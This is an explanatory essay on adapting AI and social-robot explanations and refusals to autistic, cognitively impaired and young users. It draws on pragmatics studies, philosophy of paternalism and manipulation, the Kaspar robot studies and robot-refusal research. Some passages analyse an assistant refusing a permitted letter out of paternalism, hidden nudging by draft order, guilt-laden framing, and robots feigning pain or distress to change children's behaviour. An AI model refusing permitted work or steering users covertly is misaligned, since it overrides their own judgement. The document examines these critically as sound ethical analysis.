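# Adapting AI explanations and refusals to neurodivergent, cognitively impaired and young users

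## What can be adapted, and what paternalism and manipulation mean

AI assistants and social robots talk with people who differ in how they process language, work out what others mean and respond to being refused. An assistant, or chatbot, is a language model that a company offers to the public for help and conversation. A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text how to reply to written or spoken requests. Some users are neurodivergent, meaning their minds work differently from those of the neurotypical majority, as in autism, ADHD or dyslexia. Others have an intellectual disability or dementia, or are children. Developers can adapt an assistant's explanations and refusals to these users, but doing so risks paternalism, which roughly means deciding for people who could decide for themselves, and manipulation, which means steering people by means they cannot see or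 resist.

Suppose a woman with a stomach bug asks an assistant to write a sick note in her doctor's name. The assistant could hint at a refusal: "Sick notes normally come from a doctor who has examined you." It could refuse flatly: "I can't help with that." Or it could refuse plainly, give a reason and offer a next step: "I won't write this note, because it would be a forgery. I can help you tell your manager, in your own name, that you are ill."

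A reader who takes words literally will read the hint as a fact about sick notes and may ask again. She can tell from the flat no that the assistant has refused, but not whether "that" covers the doctor's name or any message about being ill. The plain no leaves her the least to work out. For a reader with poor working memory (the capacity to hold information in mind while using it), the flat no is the easiest to remember. The plain no has three parts, and she might forget one if the assistant put the offer of help first and the refusal last. A ten-year-old who wants a note for school could understand the hint and still not see what is wrong with using a doctor's name. He might hear the flat no as a telling-off. The plain no doesn't suit him as written, because it uses the word "forgery", which he doesn't know, and mentions a manager, which he doesn't have.

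These are guesses, and research on implied meaning supports them only in part. That research also covers everyday answers and requests, which may not work in quite the same way as refusals. Wilson and Bishop (2020), in *Judging meaning*, showed adults short cartoons in which one character answers a question indirectly. In one, a character who is asked whether he heard what the police said replies that a lot of trains were going past. Autistic adults understood 22.3 of 36 such answers on average and non-autistic adults 28.9, a large difference. Test scores could be used to distinguish autistic from non-autistic participants correctly about three times in four. But scores ranged from 10 to 35 among the autistic adults and from 8 to 36 among the others, so a diagnosis does not show how well a particular person will understand a hint.

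The gap shrank when Wilson and Bishop (2022), in *Stage 2 registered report*, replaced the "don't know" button with "maybe yes" and "maybe no". The 102 autistic adults averaged 35.75 out of 40, against 37.27 for 109 controls. That is one or two extra misses per person, with a few people missing many more. In their earlier work, autistic participants who had pressed "don't know" mostly got the same items right once that button was gone, which suggests that a hint can leave a reader unsure without misleading her. In the 2022 study, autistic participants' confidence and accuracy were both slightly lower, although Wilson and Bishop had expected low confidence to be the main difference. Nearly three-quarters of the autistic participants had a degree or were studying for one, and Wilson and Bishop warn that the results may not apply to people with learning disabilities.

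In *Autistic and non-autistic adults use discourse context to determine a speaker's intention*, Frost, Nagano and Zane (2024) asked 26 autistic and 26 non-autistic students to read stories ending in a remark such as "I'm thirsty" and judge whether the speaker wanted something or was just commenting. They found no difference between the groups. Skill at recognising emotions, rather than an autism diagnosis, predicted correct answers. They also review research showing that children begin to understand hints between about four and six. In one study, autistic and non-autistic children aged 8 to 11 explained hints equally well, so the ten-year-old may understand the hint better than adults expect.

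Some people with lower general ability have more difficulty understanding indirect requests. *Understanding indirect requests for information in high-functioning autism* describes an experiment by Paul and Cohen with autistic adults whose mental age was four to seven. When told that they shouldn't colour a house blue, they tended to colour it blue. A refusal that begins "you shouldn't ask for a note in a doctor's name" could fail in the same way, because the reader might take in the idea of the note but miss the "shouldn't".

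### Form, content and boundary

All three replies to the woman with the stomach bug have the same boundary between what the assistant does and what it declines to do. They differ in form, which is how the assistant puts things, including the length, the order, and whether the no is open or implied. The plain no also has more content, meaning advice and explanation, because it gives a reason and offers another message.

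A developer can change one of these without changing the others. For the ten-year-old, replacing "forgery" with "pretending to be the doctor" changes the form. Sending him to a parent, who can write to the school, changes the content. If the assistant refused to help him write any message about being ill, that would move the boundary, and he would lose help that an adult gets. Changes of form seem easiest to defend because the user gets the same help in words she can use, though form can also steer people.

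Causal framing is the choice of which true cause to name when an event has several. The assistant can truthfully say it won't write the note because the note would be a forgery, or because its developer forbids such notes. The first reason points the user towards an honest message, while the second may lead her to try another chatbot.

### The users

Clinicians define autism partly by lasting difficulties with social communication. ADHD affects attention and impulse control. Intellectual disability begins in childhood and limits reasoning and everyday skills, whereas people with dementia lose memory and thinking abilities they once had. Childhood is a temporary stage of life rather than a condition.

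The labels are much less informative about an individual than one might hope. Litman and colleagues, in *Decomposition of phenotypic heterogeneity in autism reveals underlying genetic programs*, used 239 traits to sort 5,392 autistic people into four classes. *Diagnostic inflation in autism spectrum disorder* lists them as moderate challenges (the largest), broadly affected, social/behavioural, and mixed with developmental delays. An assistant can't infer a user's class from knowing only that the user is autistic, and people also differ within each class.

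Children with ADHD have weaker working memory on average. *Working memory and inhibitory control deficits in children with ADHD* puts the usual estimate of the difference at about 0.7 standard deviations, and possibly far more on tests that measure working memory better. But *Cognitive Profiles are Better Predictors of Literacy Attainment Than Diagnostic Outcomes* cites a study by Kofler and colleagues in which 62% of children with ADHD had a working-memory difficulty, and one by Coghill in which 18.7% had no significant difficulty on any of nine cognitive tasks. Shortening every reply for every user with ADHD would therefore help some of them but give the rest less information than they could use.

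Many autistic people also hide the traits that an assistant might adapt to. Masking means suppressing autistic behaviour or identity, consciously or not, to pass as neurotypical. *Development and Validation of the Camouflaging Autistic Traits Questionnaire (CAT-Q)* gives the example of forcing oneself to make eye contact. Everyone manages impressions to some extent, but *Reclaiming selfhood* says masking differs because autistic people are concealing their autism itself, across many areas of life and often under pressure of stigma. Masking seems to be tiring. In the research that *The relationship between autistic camouflaging and mental health* reviews, exhaustion is the mental-health aspect that studies report most often. So an assistant that advises an autistic user to make more eye contact at work may be recommending something tiring, and the user may want to know that before deciding.

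The sociologist Damian Milton, who is himself autistic, named the "double empathy problem" in *On the Ontological Status of Autism* (2012). He argued that when people of different dispositions misunderstand each other, the failure lies in the interaction and both of them experience it. Autistic and neurotypical people often lack insight into each other's minds, but autistic people meet the breakdown every day, while neurotypical people find it strange and can blame the other person. In the sick note example, the reader and the writer of the hint misjudged each other, so the problem was not only on the reader's side.

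The evidence for the idea is mixed. *Communication in Autistic Adults* reports supporting findings, including that non-autistic people struggle to read autistic people's mental states, and that mutual gaze goes with better rapport in non-autistic pairs but worse rapport in autistic ones. In the best-known experiment, 72 people passed a story down a chain, and chains that mixed autistic and non-autistic people lost more of it. *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people* (Crompton, Foster and colleagues, 2025) repeated this with 311 people at three sites and found that mixed chains did as well as the others. Unexpectedly, the autistic chains lost detail from the fictional story slightly faster than the non-autistic ones. Telling people about each other's diagnoses improved rapport but didn't affect how much they passed on. These results considerably weaken the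 evidence that people are worse at conveying facts in mixed company. They don't undermine Milton's broader point, because people can pass on a story accurately and still misread each other's motives.

### Paternalism

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, an act or omission is paternalistic if it interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, lacks that person's consent, and is motivated only by the belief that it will do them good. Lying to someone counts as interference, and so does withholding information they have a right to have.

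By this test, the refusal to write the sick note is not paternalistic. The assistant declines because the note would misuse the doctor's name and deceive the employer, and it would decline even if the user stood to gain. Giving short replies to someone who asked for them isn't paternalistic either, because she consented. A refusal would be paternalistic if the woman said she was autistic and asked for help with a blunt letter of complaint to her manager, and the assistant refused because its developer assumed that autistic people misjudge such letters. That refusal would meet all three conditions, since she never agreed to this protection and her own good is the whole reason for it.

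That does not yet make the refusal wrong, since philosophers disagree about when paternalism is justified. Soft paternalism, as Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, defines it, allows interference only where the person did not choose in a substantially voluntary way. John Stuart Mill's example is a man about to walk on to a damaged bridge, whom nobody can warn because he speaks another language. The soft paternalist holds him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, and if he knows and still wants to cross, lets him go. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him anyway. In short, the soft kind protects someone who cannot make the choice competently, and the hard kind overrides someone who can. (The law has its own test of competence, decision-making capacity, which it applies to one decision at a time.)

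Soft paternalism lets the assistant ask roughly one question about the letter, which is whether the user realises that her manager could take it as a threat to resign. Once she says yes, the assistant should help her write the letter. Mill also put the burden of proof on anyone who interferes with an adult of sound mind, but with a child he put it on whoever objects to the interference. A diagnosis of autism or ADHD does not by itself shift that burden for an adult.

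### Manipulation

Manipulation is harder to define. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines it as hidden influence, in which someone intentionally and covertly influences another person's decision by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. The influence is hidden if the target is unaware of it and could not easily discover it by asking herself what was influencing her. Persuasion offers her reasons she can examine, and coercion removes her other options, but both are done openly. Ways to manipulate someone include deceiving them, playing on their guilt, and framing a true statement to favour one conclusion.

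*The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) points out that people commonly call nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips manipulative, even though these are hard to miss. This is a difficulty for defining manipulation as hidden influence. Susser and colleagues suspect that open guilt-tripping is usually a failed attempt at hidden manipulation, but that explanation seems strained for nagging, which works well in the open. A wider definition fits these cases better. On this definition, manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's own judgement, either by being covert or by working through a weakness.

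Whether influence is hidden also depends on the reader. If an assistant adds, "Of course, your colleagues will have to cover for you", most people will recognise a guilt trip, but a very literal reader may take it as information about staffing and not notice the pressure. It is also unclear who, if anyone, intended that pressure, and philosophers dispute whether manipulation requires intention. The sentence might come from a company's instructions, or it might have emerged from the language model's training without anyone choosing it.

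In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser and colleagues treat the threat to autonomy as the deepest harm of manipulation. *Autonomy and online manipulation* replies that someone can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, and that only empirical tests can show whether a manipulative technology reduces autonomy. Susser and colleagues accept that a large enough benefit can justify manipulation, so calling something manipulative means that it does a harm that needs justification.

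### Avoiding one failure and committing the other

The developer might respond to complaints about the refused letter by dropping the refusal. The assistant would then help with any letter, but it would put a mild draft first and the blunt one last, and mention only the true reasons that favour the mild one. The user could still pick either. This is a nudge, a change in how options are presented that doesn't forbid any of them or make any much harder or more expensive to choose. The *Paternalism* entry notes that nothing in the definition of a nudge meets the condition about interfering with liberty. The developer therefore escapes the charge of paternalism but deserves the charge of manipulation, because the arrangement relies on the user's tendency to take whatever comes first and she doesn't know it is there.

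Causal framing can do the same without any false statement. Patients are more likely to choose an operation when they hear that 90% survive it than when they hear that 10% die, and *The Ethics of Manipulation* allows that selecting which true information to present might be manipulative. Defenders of nudging reply that some framing is unavoidable, because a doctor has to give one figure first and an assistant has to name some cause. The entry answers that this doesn't make every framing acceptable, just as the inevitability of bumping into people on a crowded subway car doesn't entitle a passenger to push a rival for a job out of the door.

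An open refusal ("I won't help with this letter, because I think you would regret it") is paternalistic but hides nothing. If the assistant falsely claimed, for the user's own good, that it couldn't write letters to managers, it would be both paternalistic and manipulative.

The developer of the two-draft version has a fairly simple remedy, which is to have the assistant say that it put the mild draft first because it expects that draft to be better received. This disclosure need not weaken the effect of the ordering much. The *Paternalism* entry cites a study of end-of-life care in which a default option kept its effect even after the researchers told people that they had chosen it because defaults usually work. The remedy does assume that the user takes in the notice and remembers it when she chooses. A user with poor working memory may not, so for her the notice should be next to the drafts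 and short enough to remember.

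## The Kaspar robot and causal explanations for autistic children

Kaspar is a child-sized robot that researchers at the University of Hertfordshire developed in 2005 to help autistic children practise social skills. It is about 56 centimetres tall and has a simplified human face. It can blink, nod, wave and smile, and it reacts when a child handles it roughly. In a project called Kaspar Explains, the Hertfordshire team and computer scientists at King's College London had the robot give a causal explanation when a child made a mistake in a game. A causal explanation is a statement of why something happened or failed to happen, such as "I cannot see the animal, because you are holding it too high". The researchers had to define a cause precisely enough for a computer program and decide which cause the robot should name when there were several.

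### Seeing what someone else sees

The games teach visual perspective taking, which means working out what another person sees. *Robot-mediated intervention can assist children with autism to develop visual perspective taking* (Lakatos, Wood and colleagues, 2021) describes two levels of it. At level one, a child can tell whether someone else can see an object or something is blocking their view. At level two, the child also understands that two people looking at the same object from different places may see different things. Most children reach level one at 18 to 24 months and level two at four or five years.

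It is not clear how much difficulty autistic people have with visual perspective taking. *A review of visual perspective taking in autism spectrum disorder* (Pearson, Ropar and Hamilton, 2013) found inconsistent results at both levels. A more recent summary in *Attenuated selective attention during visual perspective taking in autism* reports fairly consistent evidence of weaker level-two performance in middle childhood and adolescence, and less consistent evidence in adults. In *The Neural Oscillatory Basis of Perspective‐Taking in Autistic and Non‐Autistic Adolescents*, autistic participants took longer to answer only when the other viewpoint was at a wide angle to their own. *Autistic Adults Show Similar Performance and Sensitivity to Social Cues* found little difference between autistic and non-autistic adults, although it cites conflicting earlier studies. Many autistic children may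 develop the skill later or in a different way, so some who struggle with the games at eight would probably learn it without a robot.

In *Kaspar Explains*, Sarda Gou, Lakatos and colleagues used four games with six questions each. In the picture game, six animal pictures are spread around the room, and the child has to fetch the one Kaspar asks for and hold it in front of the robot's eyes. In the cube game, the child has a cube with a different animal on each side and must turn the requested animal towards Kaspar, so she sees a different animal herself. In the head game, the pictures stay where they are and the child turns Kaspar's head until it faces the right one. The last game uses a turntable divided by partitions. For three questions, the child spins it until the requested animal is on Kaspar's side. For the other three, a researcher spins it and the robot asks, "What animal can I see?"

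Only three of the 24 questions ask the child to state what Kaspar sees. A child could answer most of the others correctly by learning where to put things, without thinking about the robot's view. The researchers say they ordered the games from easy to hard, but Lakatos and colleagues had classed a very similar head game as level one and a similar cube game as level two, which would put the head game before the cube game.

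### What counts as a cause

The definition of a cause comes from Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, whose theory deals with "actual causes", meaning the causes of one particular event rather than general laws. In *Kaspar Causally Explains*, Araujo, Holthaus and colleagues set out a version of this definition and illustrate it with the question of why Kaspar can't see a picture of a lion. Kaspar and the picture are on a table. A teacher presses a button that shuts Kaspar's eyes, and wind from an open window blows the picture off the table.

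The theory starts with a model, which is a list of variables and equations connecting them. Factors outside the model determine some of the variables, in this case whether someone pressed the button and whether the window is open. The equations determine the rest. Kaspar's eyes are shut (1) if someone pressed the button and open (0) if not. The picture has fallen (1) if the window is open and is on the table (0) if not. Whether Kaspar sees the lion (1 for yes, 0 for no) follows from

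sees = 1 − max(eyes shut, picture fallen)

The robot sees the lion only if both variables on the right are 0, which leaves four possible situations:

| Kaspar's eyes | The picture | Does Kaspar see the lion? |
|---|---|---|
| Open | On the table | Yes |
| Open | Fallen | No |
| Shut | On the table | No |
| Shut | Fallen | No (what actually happened) |

The obvious test of a cause, whether the outcome would have been different without it, fails in this example. If the picture had stayed on the table, Kaspar still wouldn't have seen it, because its eyes were shut. If Kaspar's eyes had been open, it still wouldn't have seen the picture, because the picture had fallen. The test therefore wrongly implies that neither event caused the outcome.

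Halpern and Pearl avoid the problem by allowing other facts to vary during the test. An event is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The event and the outcome both really happened.
2. The outcome depends on the event, at least once certain other variables take new values. With those new values in place, changing the event must make the outcome go away. But if the event stays as it was, the outcome must remain, whether all, some or none of the other variables take their new values.
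3. The event has no unnecessary parts. If one part of it would meet the second condition alone, the whole is not a cause.

The fallen picture meets the first condition because it did fall and Kaspar can't see the lion. It also meets the second. With Kaspar's eyes open, putting the picture back gives 1 − max(0, 0) = 1, so Kaspar sees the lion. Leaving the picture on the floor gives 1 − max(0, 1) = 0 with the eyes open and 1 − max(1, 1) = 0 with them shut, so opening the eyes alone doesn't let Kaspar see the lion. The third condition holds because the event is a single fact. The fallen picture is therefore a cause. The same steps with the two events swapped show that the shut eyes are also a cause. The combination of both is not a cause, because either is enough without the other.

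Without the second half of condition two, the definition would be too broad. An event would only have to matter under some set of changes, and many irrelevant events could meet that test because the changes themselves could be responsible for the different outcome.

### Which cause the robot names

A child can easily make two mistakes at once. In an example from Araujo and colleagues, Kaspar is asleep and the picture is too far away. The theory counts both facts as causes and gives no reason to prefer either. To avoid overwhelming the child, the robot names only one, following a priority order that experts set in advance. The child then gets a chance to correct that mistake, and the program runs again. If the order put distance above sleep, the robot would tell the child to bring the picture closer while Kaspar's eyes were closed, which would be bad advice even though the distance is a real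 cause.

The wording of an explanation is a separate choice. Of the 16 sentences Araujo and colleagues prepared, eight are about how the child is holding the object ("you are holding it too low"), three are about it not being the animal Kaspar asked for, three are about an obstacle such as a wall, and two are about the position of Kaspar's head. In the cube game, when the animal is too far left, the robot's reason is "you are holding it too far left". In the head game, the program records the same value of the same variable, but the robot's reason is "my head is too far right". The child caused the problem in both games, because she turned the head in the head game, but only the first sentence mentions her. The wording for distance differs in a similar way, with Araujo and colleagues listing "you are holding it too close" and Sarda Gou and colleagues giving the example "it is too close to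 my eyes".

"You are holding it too high" and "My eyes point straight ahead, and the picture is above them" are both true, but they frame the cause differently. The first puts the fault with the child, while the second describes a mismatch between two positions, which is closer to what the games are supposed to teach. The first has a practical advantage, because the child knows at once that she should lower the picture, but she could follow it without considering what Kaspar sees. A combined version, such as "The picture is above my eyes. Please lower it", would be only slightly longer.

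Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg argue in *Learning from explanations* that explanations usually convey more than they state, including how normal the named cause was. If so, "because you are holding it too high" may suggest that the child did something odd and that the robot's position was normal. A child who doesn't pick up such implications might not take it that way, but there is no good reason to assume that a particular autistic child will miss them.

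The program can't name a cause that its model has no variable for. If a child held a picture slightly too high, most people would just look up. Kaspar doesn't, and this is arguably as much a cause of the problem as the child not holding the picture lower. But the model has no variable for the robot's failure to look up. It records only the picture's height, as "correct", "high" or "low" relative to where the robot is looking. The designers had therefore placed much of the fault with the child before the program calculated anything.

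Before the school study, 20 adults watched videos of all 16 explanations and rated them on eight statements, such as whether the explanation had enough detail. The average rating was above the neutral point for every video and every statement. These ratings are weak evidence of how well the explanations would work for autistic children. The adults were research students or staff at the two universities that ran the project, and they presumably already understood that a robot can't see through a wall. They also had no alternative wordings to compare. Sarda Gou and colleagues call them neurotypical, although the survey collected no personal data beyond attitudes to robots. According to Mousavi, in *Explaining what Kaspar can see*, the ratings were originally meant to show whether explanations are likely to promote trust, which is different from whether a child learns from them.

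### The school study

Ten autistic children aged seven to ten, nine boys and one girl, took part at their school. Their teachers had advised on which children were suitable, for example those who had trouble with perspective taking. Each child had three sessions within two weeks, with at least a day between sessions. Sarda Gou and colleagues randomly assigned the children to two groups. One group had explanations in the first and third sessions and a control session in the second, and the other had the reverse. The effect size they report implies five children in each group.

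A researcher controlled the robot remotely from a keyboard, an arrangement known as Wizard of Oz. The robot relied on this operator to watch the child and enter what the child did. The program then worked out why the robot couldn't see a picture and matched the causes to one of the prepared explanations.

The children got 323 of 394 actions right (82%) in the sessions with explanations and 238 of 338 (70%) in the control sessions. An analysis of variance, which compares the difference between conditions with the variation within them, gave F(1,28) = 4.461 and p = .04. If explanations made no difference and the test's assumptions held, a difference at least this large would occur about 4% of the time.

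One of those assumptions doesn't hold, so the p value of .04 is best ignored. The test treats the 30 sessions as if they came from 30 different children, but each child supplied three. Sessions from the same child tend to be alike, so they contain less information than sessions from separate children. A test that compared each child's sessions with one another could have found a clearer effect, so the effect isn't necessarily smaller than it looks. But the paper also describes the result as a difference between the two groups of children, and the test certainly overstates the evidence for that, since there were only ten children to compare.

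The first session gives better evidence because each child counts once and only half of them heard explanations. The share of correct actions was about 28 percentage points higher with explanations (95% confidence interval 13 to 43 points, p = .003). This result would remain significant after correcting for testing three sessions separately. There was no difference in session two (p = .979) and no clear one in session three (p = .262).

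Still, each group had only five children, and nobody tested them on the games beforehand. Random assignment makes groups similar on average, but with ten children it could easily have put two or three of the more able ones in the same group. The people who scored the videos could also hear whether the robot was explaining, although two scorers agreed closely on the one-fifth of the videos that they both scored.

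Second attempts could have inflated the success rate in the sessions with explanations, but the effect is fairly small. With five children in each group, there were 15 of these sessions and 360 questions in them, but the researchers counted 394 actions, so some must have been second attempts. A child who holds the picture too high, hears why and lowers it could score one mistake and one success, while a child in a control session who makes the same mistake and moves on scores only the mistake. But each of the 71 mistakes can lead to at most one corrected answer. Even if all of them did, the children got 252 of 323 first attempts right, or 78%, which is still well above the 70% in the control sessions.

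The greater difficulty is that Sarda Gou and colleagues give conflicting accounts of the control sessions. They say in describing each game that children in these sessions got no feedback at all, but in describing the design they say that the children got positive feedback when they succeeded and went without only the explanations. If there was no feedback, the benefit may have come from praise, or just from learning whether an answer was right. If there was praise, a child could at least infer from silence that something was wrong, and the comparison is fairer.

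Neither version shows that naming a cause is what helps. Testing that would have required control sessions in which the robot responded to mistakes without giving a cause, by saying "Not yet, try again" or "Lower the picture". "Lower the picture" tells a child almost everything they need from "you are holding it too high". If it worked equally well, naming the cause would add no benefit. The study supports telling autistic children what went wrong over telling them nothing, which is useful to know but not very surprising.

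### Whether the learning lasts

The 2023 paper's abstract concludes that the children improved faster with explanations, and that both groups ended up with a similar share of correct answers. The discussion adds that the children kept what they had learned until the last session. *Kaspar explains* (Holthaus, Lakatos and Sarda Gou, 2026), a journal article on the whole project, says in its abstract that explanations can help children "better understand and retain" aspects of perspective taking. That abstract reports the same design, number of children and p value (.04) as the 2023 paper, so the claim seems to rest on the same 30 sessions.

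Those sessions provide some evidence of retention. Children who began with explanations did about as well on average when the explanations stopped, although their scores varied more. Children who first heard explanations in session two kept their improvement in session three, when the robot no longer gave any. But all this happened within two weeks, and Sarda Gou and colleagues say it is unclear whether the improvement would last longer.

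The pattern could also arise without any lasting learning. This would happen if the children who began with explanations were somewhat better at the games from the start, and explanations helped only during the session in which the robot gave them. These children would be well ahead in session one because they had both advantages. In session two the other children would have the explanations, which could cancel out the difference in ability. In session three the difference in ability would show again. The actual gap did grow again in session three, but not by enough to rule out chance. The data fit this account about as well as they fit retention.

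Practice may also explain the improvement. Before the explanation program existed, 13 autistic children played nine games with Kaspar in a study by Lakatos and colleagues. All of them eventually passed the picture, cube, head and turntable games, in some cases after many attempts. They had other help, including a screen that showed what the robot could see, but children who start slowly at these games can evidently catch up without the program's explanations. A third group that never heard explanations would have shown how much of the improvement came from practice.

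The school study also didn't test whether children could use the skill outside the games. Lakatos and colleagues did, with mixed results. Their participants improved from 67% to 79% on a test of identifying what a drawn face is looking at. They didn't improve on two tests of whether a child understands that someone else can hold a false belief. On one of those, the number who passed fell from ten to six, although the drop wasn't statistically significant. The study had no control group, so the improvement on the first test could be due to taking the same test twice or to ordinary teaching at school.

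Nobody seems to have published a replication of the comparison between explanations and no explanations. In the closest recent work, *An Exploratory Study on Humanoid Robot KASPAR in Supporting Social Skills*, Moganadas, Goh and colleagues gave 25 autistic pupils in Malaysia three sessions each with the robot in 2024. They didn't test explanations and had no control group. Teachers rated the children on 57 items before and after, and seven items changed at the 10% significance level, where five or six would be expected to by chance alone. Moganadas and colleagues conclude that the robot is effective, but their figures hardly support that.

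The evidence that children can benefit from training in perspective taking generally is somewhat better. *Visual Perspective Taking Training Improves Theory of Mind in Autistic Children* describes a trial that randomly assigned 66 children to three groups and reports that training improved their understanding of other people's minds. Only 48 completed it, a large loss for a trial of that size. The trial evaluated the training as a whole, so it doesn't show whether causal explanations add anything.

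### Whether to teach it

The Kaspar Explains team consulted teachers, parents and children about whether the games were suitable. *How to Implement Robots in Interventions for Children with Autism* involved autistic people in a wider study of how professionals could use the robot. These consultations were mainly about how to run such sessions. Autistic adults are well placed to help answer the separate question of whether autistic children should be learning this particular skill.

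Milton's double empathy problem suggests an objection. If both people contribute to a misunderstanding, a lesson in which only the autistic child has to adjust teaches her that the misunderstanding is her fault, and Kaspar never has to work out what the child sees. The objection has some force, but it seems to apply more to the wording than to the lesson itself. Knowing what another person can see is useful for tasks like showing somebody a picture, and unlike forced eye contact, learning it doesn't require a child to hide anything about herself. A robot that described both positions, and sometimes moved its own head, could teach the same skill without treating the child's position as the wrong one.

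The sessions were paternalistic only in the way school usually is. Parents gave written consent, and in Mill's view, anyone who objects to interfering with a child bears the burden of proof. The same lesson would be much harder to justify for an autistic adult who had asked an assistant for something else.

The hidden operator raises a question about manipulation, because a child who hears "I cannot see the animal" may well believe that the robot looked and failed to find it, when a person with a keyboard made that judgement. The Kaspar researchers' own ethics paper, *Ethical and Societal Challenges Facing Social and Educational Robots* (2025), stresses both transparency and human oversight, which conflict here. The operator was there partly to adapt the session to each child and make sure it went well, and telling the children about the operator might have spoiled the game for some of them.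 The explanations themselves do not seem manipulative. They engaged the child's judgement by giving her a reason that she could check by lowering the picture.

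## How social robots refuse and set limits

Kaspar also reacts to touch. Sensors on its head, shoulders, wrists, hands and feet distinguish a gentle touch from a rough one. A gentle touch sets off a line such as "You are so gentle. Thank you." A rough one sets off "Ouch, you are hurting me," a reason the child can't check. Kaspar can also hide its face behind its hands when a child slaps it. These immediate reactions are meant to teach autistic children how hard they can touch other people.

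### Kaspar's claim of pain

Costa, Lehmann and colleagues tried this with eight autistic boys aged six to ten at a school, and first described the trial in *Where is Your Nose?* (2013). The researchers classed four of the boys' diagnoses as high-functioning autism and four as low-functioning. Each boy had seven sessions of about ten minutes. The main lesson was about naming parts of the body, in which Kaspar pointed out its own head or nose and asked the boy to show his. The lesson about touch ran alongside it.

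The researchers compared videos of the first and last sessions and found no significant change in the number of gentle touches (p = .281) or rough ones (p = .381). The boys had little room to improve, since more than 90% of their touches were gentle from the start, which surprised their teachers. They may have been gentle because an experimenter was in the room, partly to stop them damaging the robot. In a fuller 2015 analysis, apparently of the same trial, the team reported that the boys touched Kaspar gently more often as the sessions went on and learned to identify body parts.

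Even if the later result is right, it doesn't show that the "Ouch" had any effect. Every boy had the same robot with the same lines, so there is no comparison with a silent Kaspar or one that says only "Too hard". In the 2013 paper, Costa and colleagues decline to draw causal conclusions because lessons at school or at home could have produced any improvement.

Kaspar feels no pain, so "you are hurting me" is false. The best defence of the line is that Kaspar is playing a part, as a puppet does. Few people would accuse a nursery teacher of lying because she made a teddy bear cry. The lesson that rough touch hurts people is true, and the boy can make his early mistakes on a robot that can't be hurt instead of on his sister. The line is also more useful than "Stop that" because it comes at once and names a cause.

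A puppet show is innocent because the audience knows about the puppeteer, but children may not know that Kaspar is pretending. Maj, Grzybowicz and Kopeć (2024), in *No, I Won't Do That*, asked children in Warsaw whether another humanoid robot, Pepper, could be angry, scared, happy, surprised or sad. On average, children aged seven to nine said yes to 4.1 of the five emotions, and those aged ten to twelve said yes to 3.2. A boy who believes Kaspar can have emotions may be gentle because he feels guilty about an injury that never happened. Playing on guilt is a standard way to manipulate someone. Mott, Fanganello and Williams (2024), in *What a Thing to Say!*, also warn that it may be deceitful for a robot to refer to emotions it cannot have.

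This objection seems to apply to the wording but not to the lesson. Kaspar could say "Too hard. That hurts people", which is about as short, true, and closer to what the boy needs to remember when Kaspar isn't there. A school that prefers the "Ouch" could tell him beforehand that Kaspar is pretending, but a child who finds the "Ouch" funny has a reason to hit the robot again. There is no evidence yet for either version.

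A single threshold for "rough" touch is a problem however the robot words its response. The 11 autism specialists interviewed for *Getting in touch with children with autism* (2020) said some autistic children seek touch and others avoid it, and they wanted robots that adults could adjust to each child. With a fixed threshold, a boy who likes firm pressure could hug Kaspar out of affection and be told he is hurting it. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems is designing a robot in a koala suit that would let adults set how it reacts to touch, based on each child's learning needs.

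### When a robot should decline an order

Kaspar's "Ouch" limits what a child does to the robot. Robots also need limits on what they do for people. Briggs, Williams and colleagues, in *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’* (2021), propose that a robot should accept an order only if it meets five conditions:

1. The robot knows how to do what the person wants.
2. It is physically able to do it.
3. It is free to do it now, given its other goals.
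4. Its role obliges it to do this for this person.
5. Doing it would not break a moral or social norm.

The first three are uncontroversial, since nobody expects a robot to do what it can't. The other two stop a robot from doing things it can do but shouldn't. In one of their examples, a builder asks for another plank and the robot rips one off the neighbour's fence. In another, a care-home resident asks a robot to come to her room, and it leaves the common area where it was supposed to stay available.

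A good refusal must make clear that it is a refusal. Briggs and colleagues advise against having a robot appear to accept an improper order and then never carry it out, because this is arguably deceptive and leaves people with a false idea of how the robot works. They also cite evidence that a robot that merely asks for clarification of an improper order can have a bad influence on bystanders and the person who gave the order.

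The refusal should also give the reason, because knowing it helps the person decide what to do next. One example is a rewritten Isaac Asimov story in which engineers on Mercury send a robot for selenium. The robot declines, and when an engineer asks why, it answers that the charts show volcanic activity in that sector. The engineer names some other sectors, and the robot sets off.

Causal framing also matters when a robot has two true reasons for refusing and must choose which to give. For example, someone might tell a robot to take money from a wallet that is out of its reach. *Tact in Noncompliance* (Jackson, Wen and Williams, 2019) recommends giving the moral reason alongside the practical one or instead of it, because a robot that mentions only its inability may seem to condone the order. The risk is more immediate with a very literal listener, who may try to help by moving the wallet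 closer if she hears only that the robot can't reach it.

People respond to a robot's refusals, at least in the laboratory. Briggs and Scheutz had adults order a small humanoid robot to knock over towers of soda cans, including a red one it had just built. The robot protested when they chose the red tower, and if they insisted, it kept protesting and eventually showed signs of distress. After three repeated requests, it obeyed. Nearly everyone who chose the red tower while others were still standing switched to another after the first protest, and between a third and a half of participants ended the task before the robot obeyed. The effect appeared again with a robot that didn't look human and with text in place of speech.

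This is some evidence that a machine's refusal can change what people do. But the robot also displayed distress it didn't feel when it refused, so we can't tell from these results how much a plain refusal with a reason would have achieved. The adults were in the same position as the boy with Kaspar, though they were presumably better able to suspect that the distress was an act.

### Face

Politeness theory, which the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson developed, can help designers decide how forceful a refusal should be. It centers on "face", the public self-image that people want to protect. Positive face is the wish to have others approve of oneself and one's wants. Negative face is the wish to act freely and without imposition. A remark that damages either is a face threat, and its seriousness depends on the relative power of the two people, how close they are and how much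 is at stake. A refusal on moral grounds threatens positive face because it expresses disapproval of what the person wanted. It can also threaten negative face by hindering what the person wants to do.

Jackson and colleagues argue that the face threat in a robot's refusal should match the seriousness of the request. To test this, they showed 58 American adults videos in which the robot Pepper teaches two students the game Battleship. One student leaves the room, and the other asks Pepper either to give a hint for winning or to check the absent student's wallet for money. Pepper answers with a question ("Are you sure that you should be asking me to look in her wallet?") or a rebuke ("You shouldn't ask me to look in her wallet. It's wrong!"). Each participant saw all four combinations of request and answer and rated the seriousness of the request, whether it would be permissible for the robot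 to comply, and the robot's harshness, likeability, politeness and directness.

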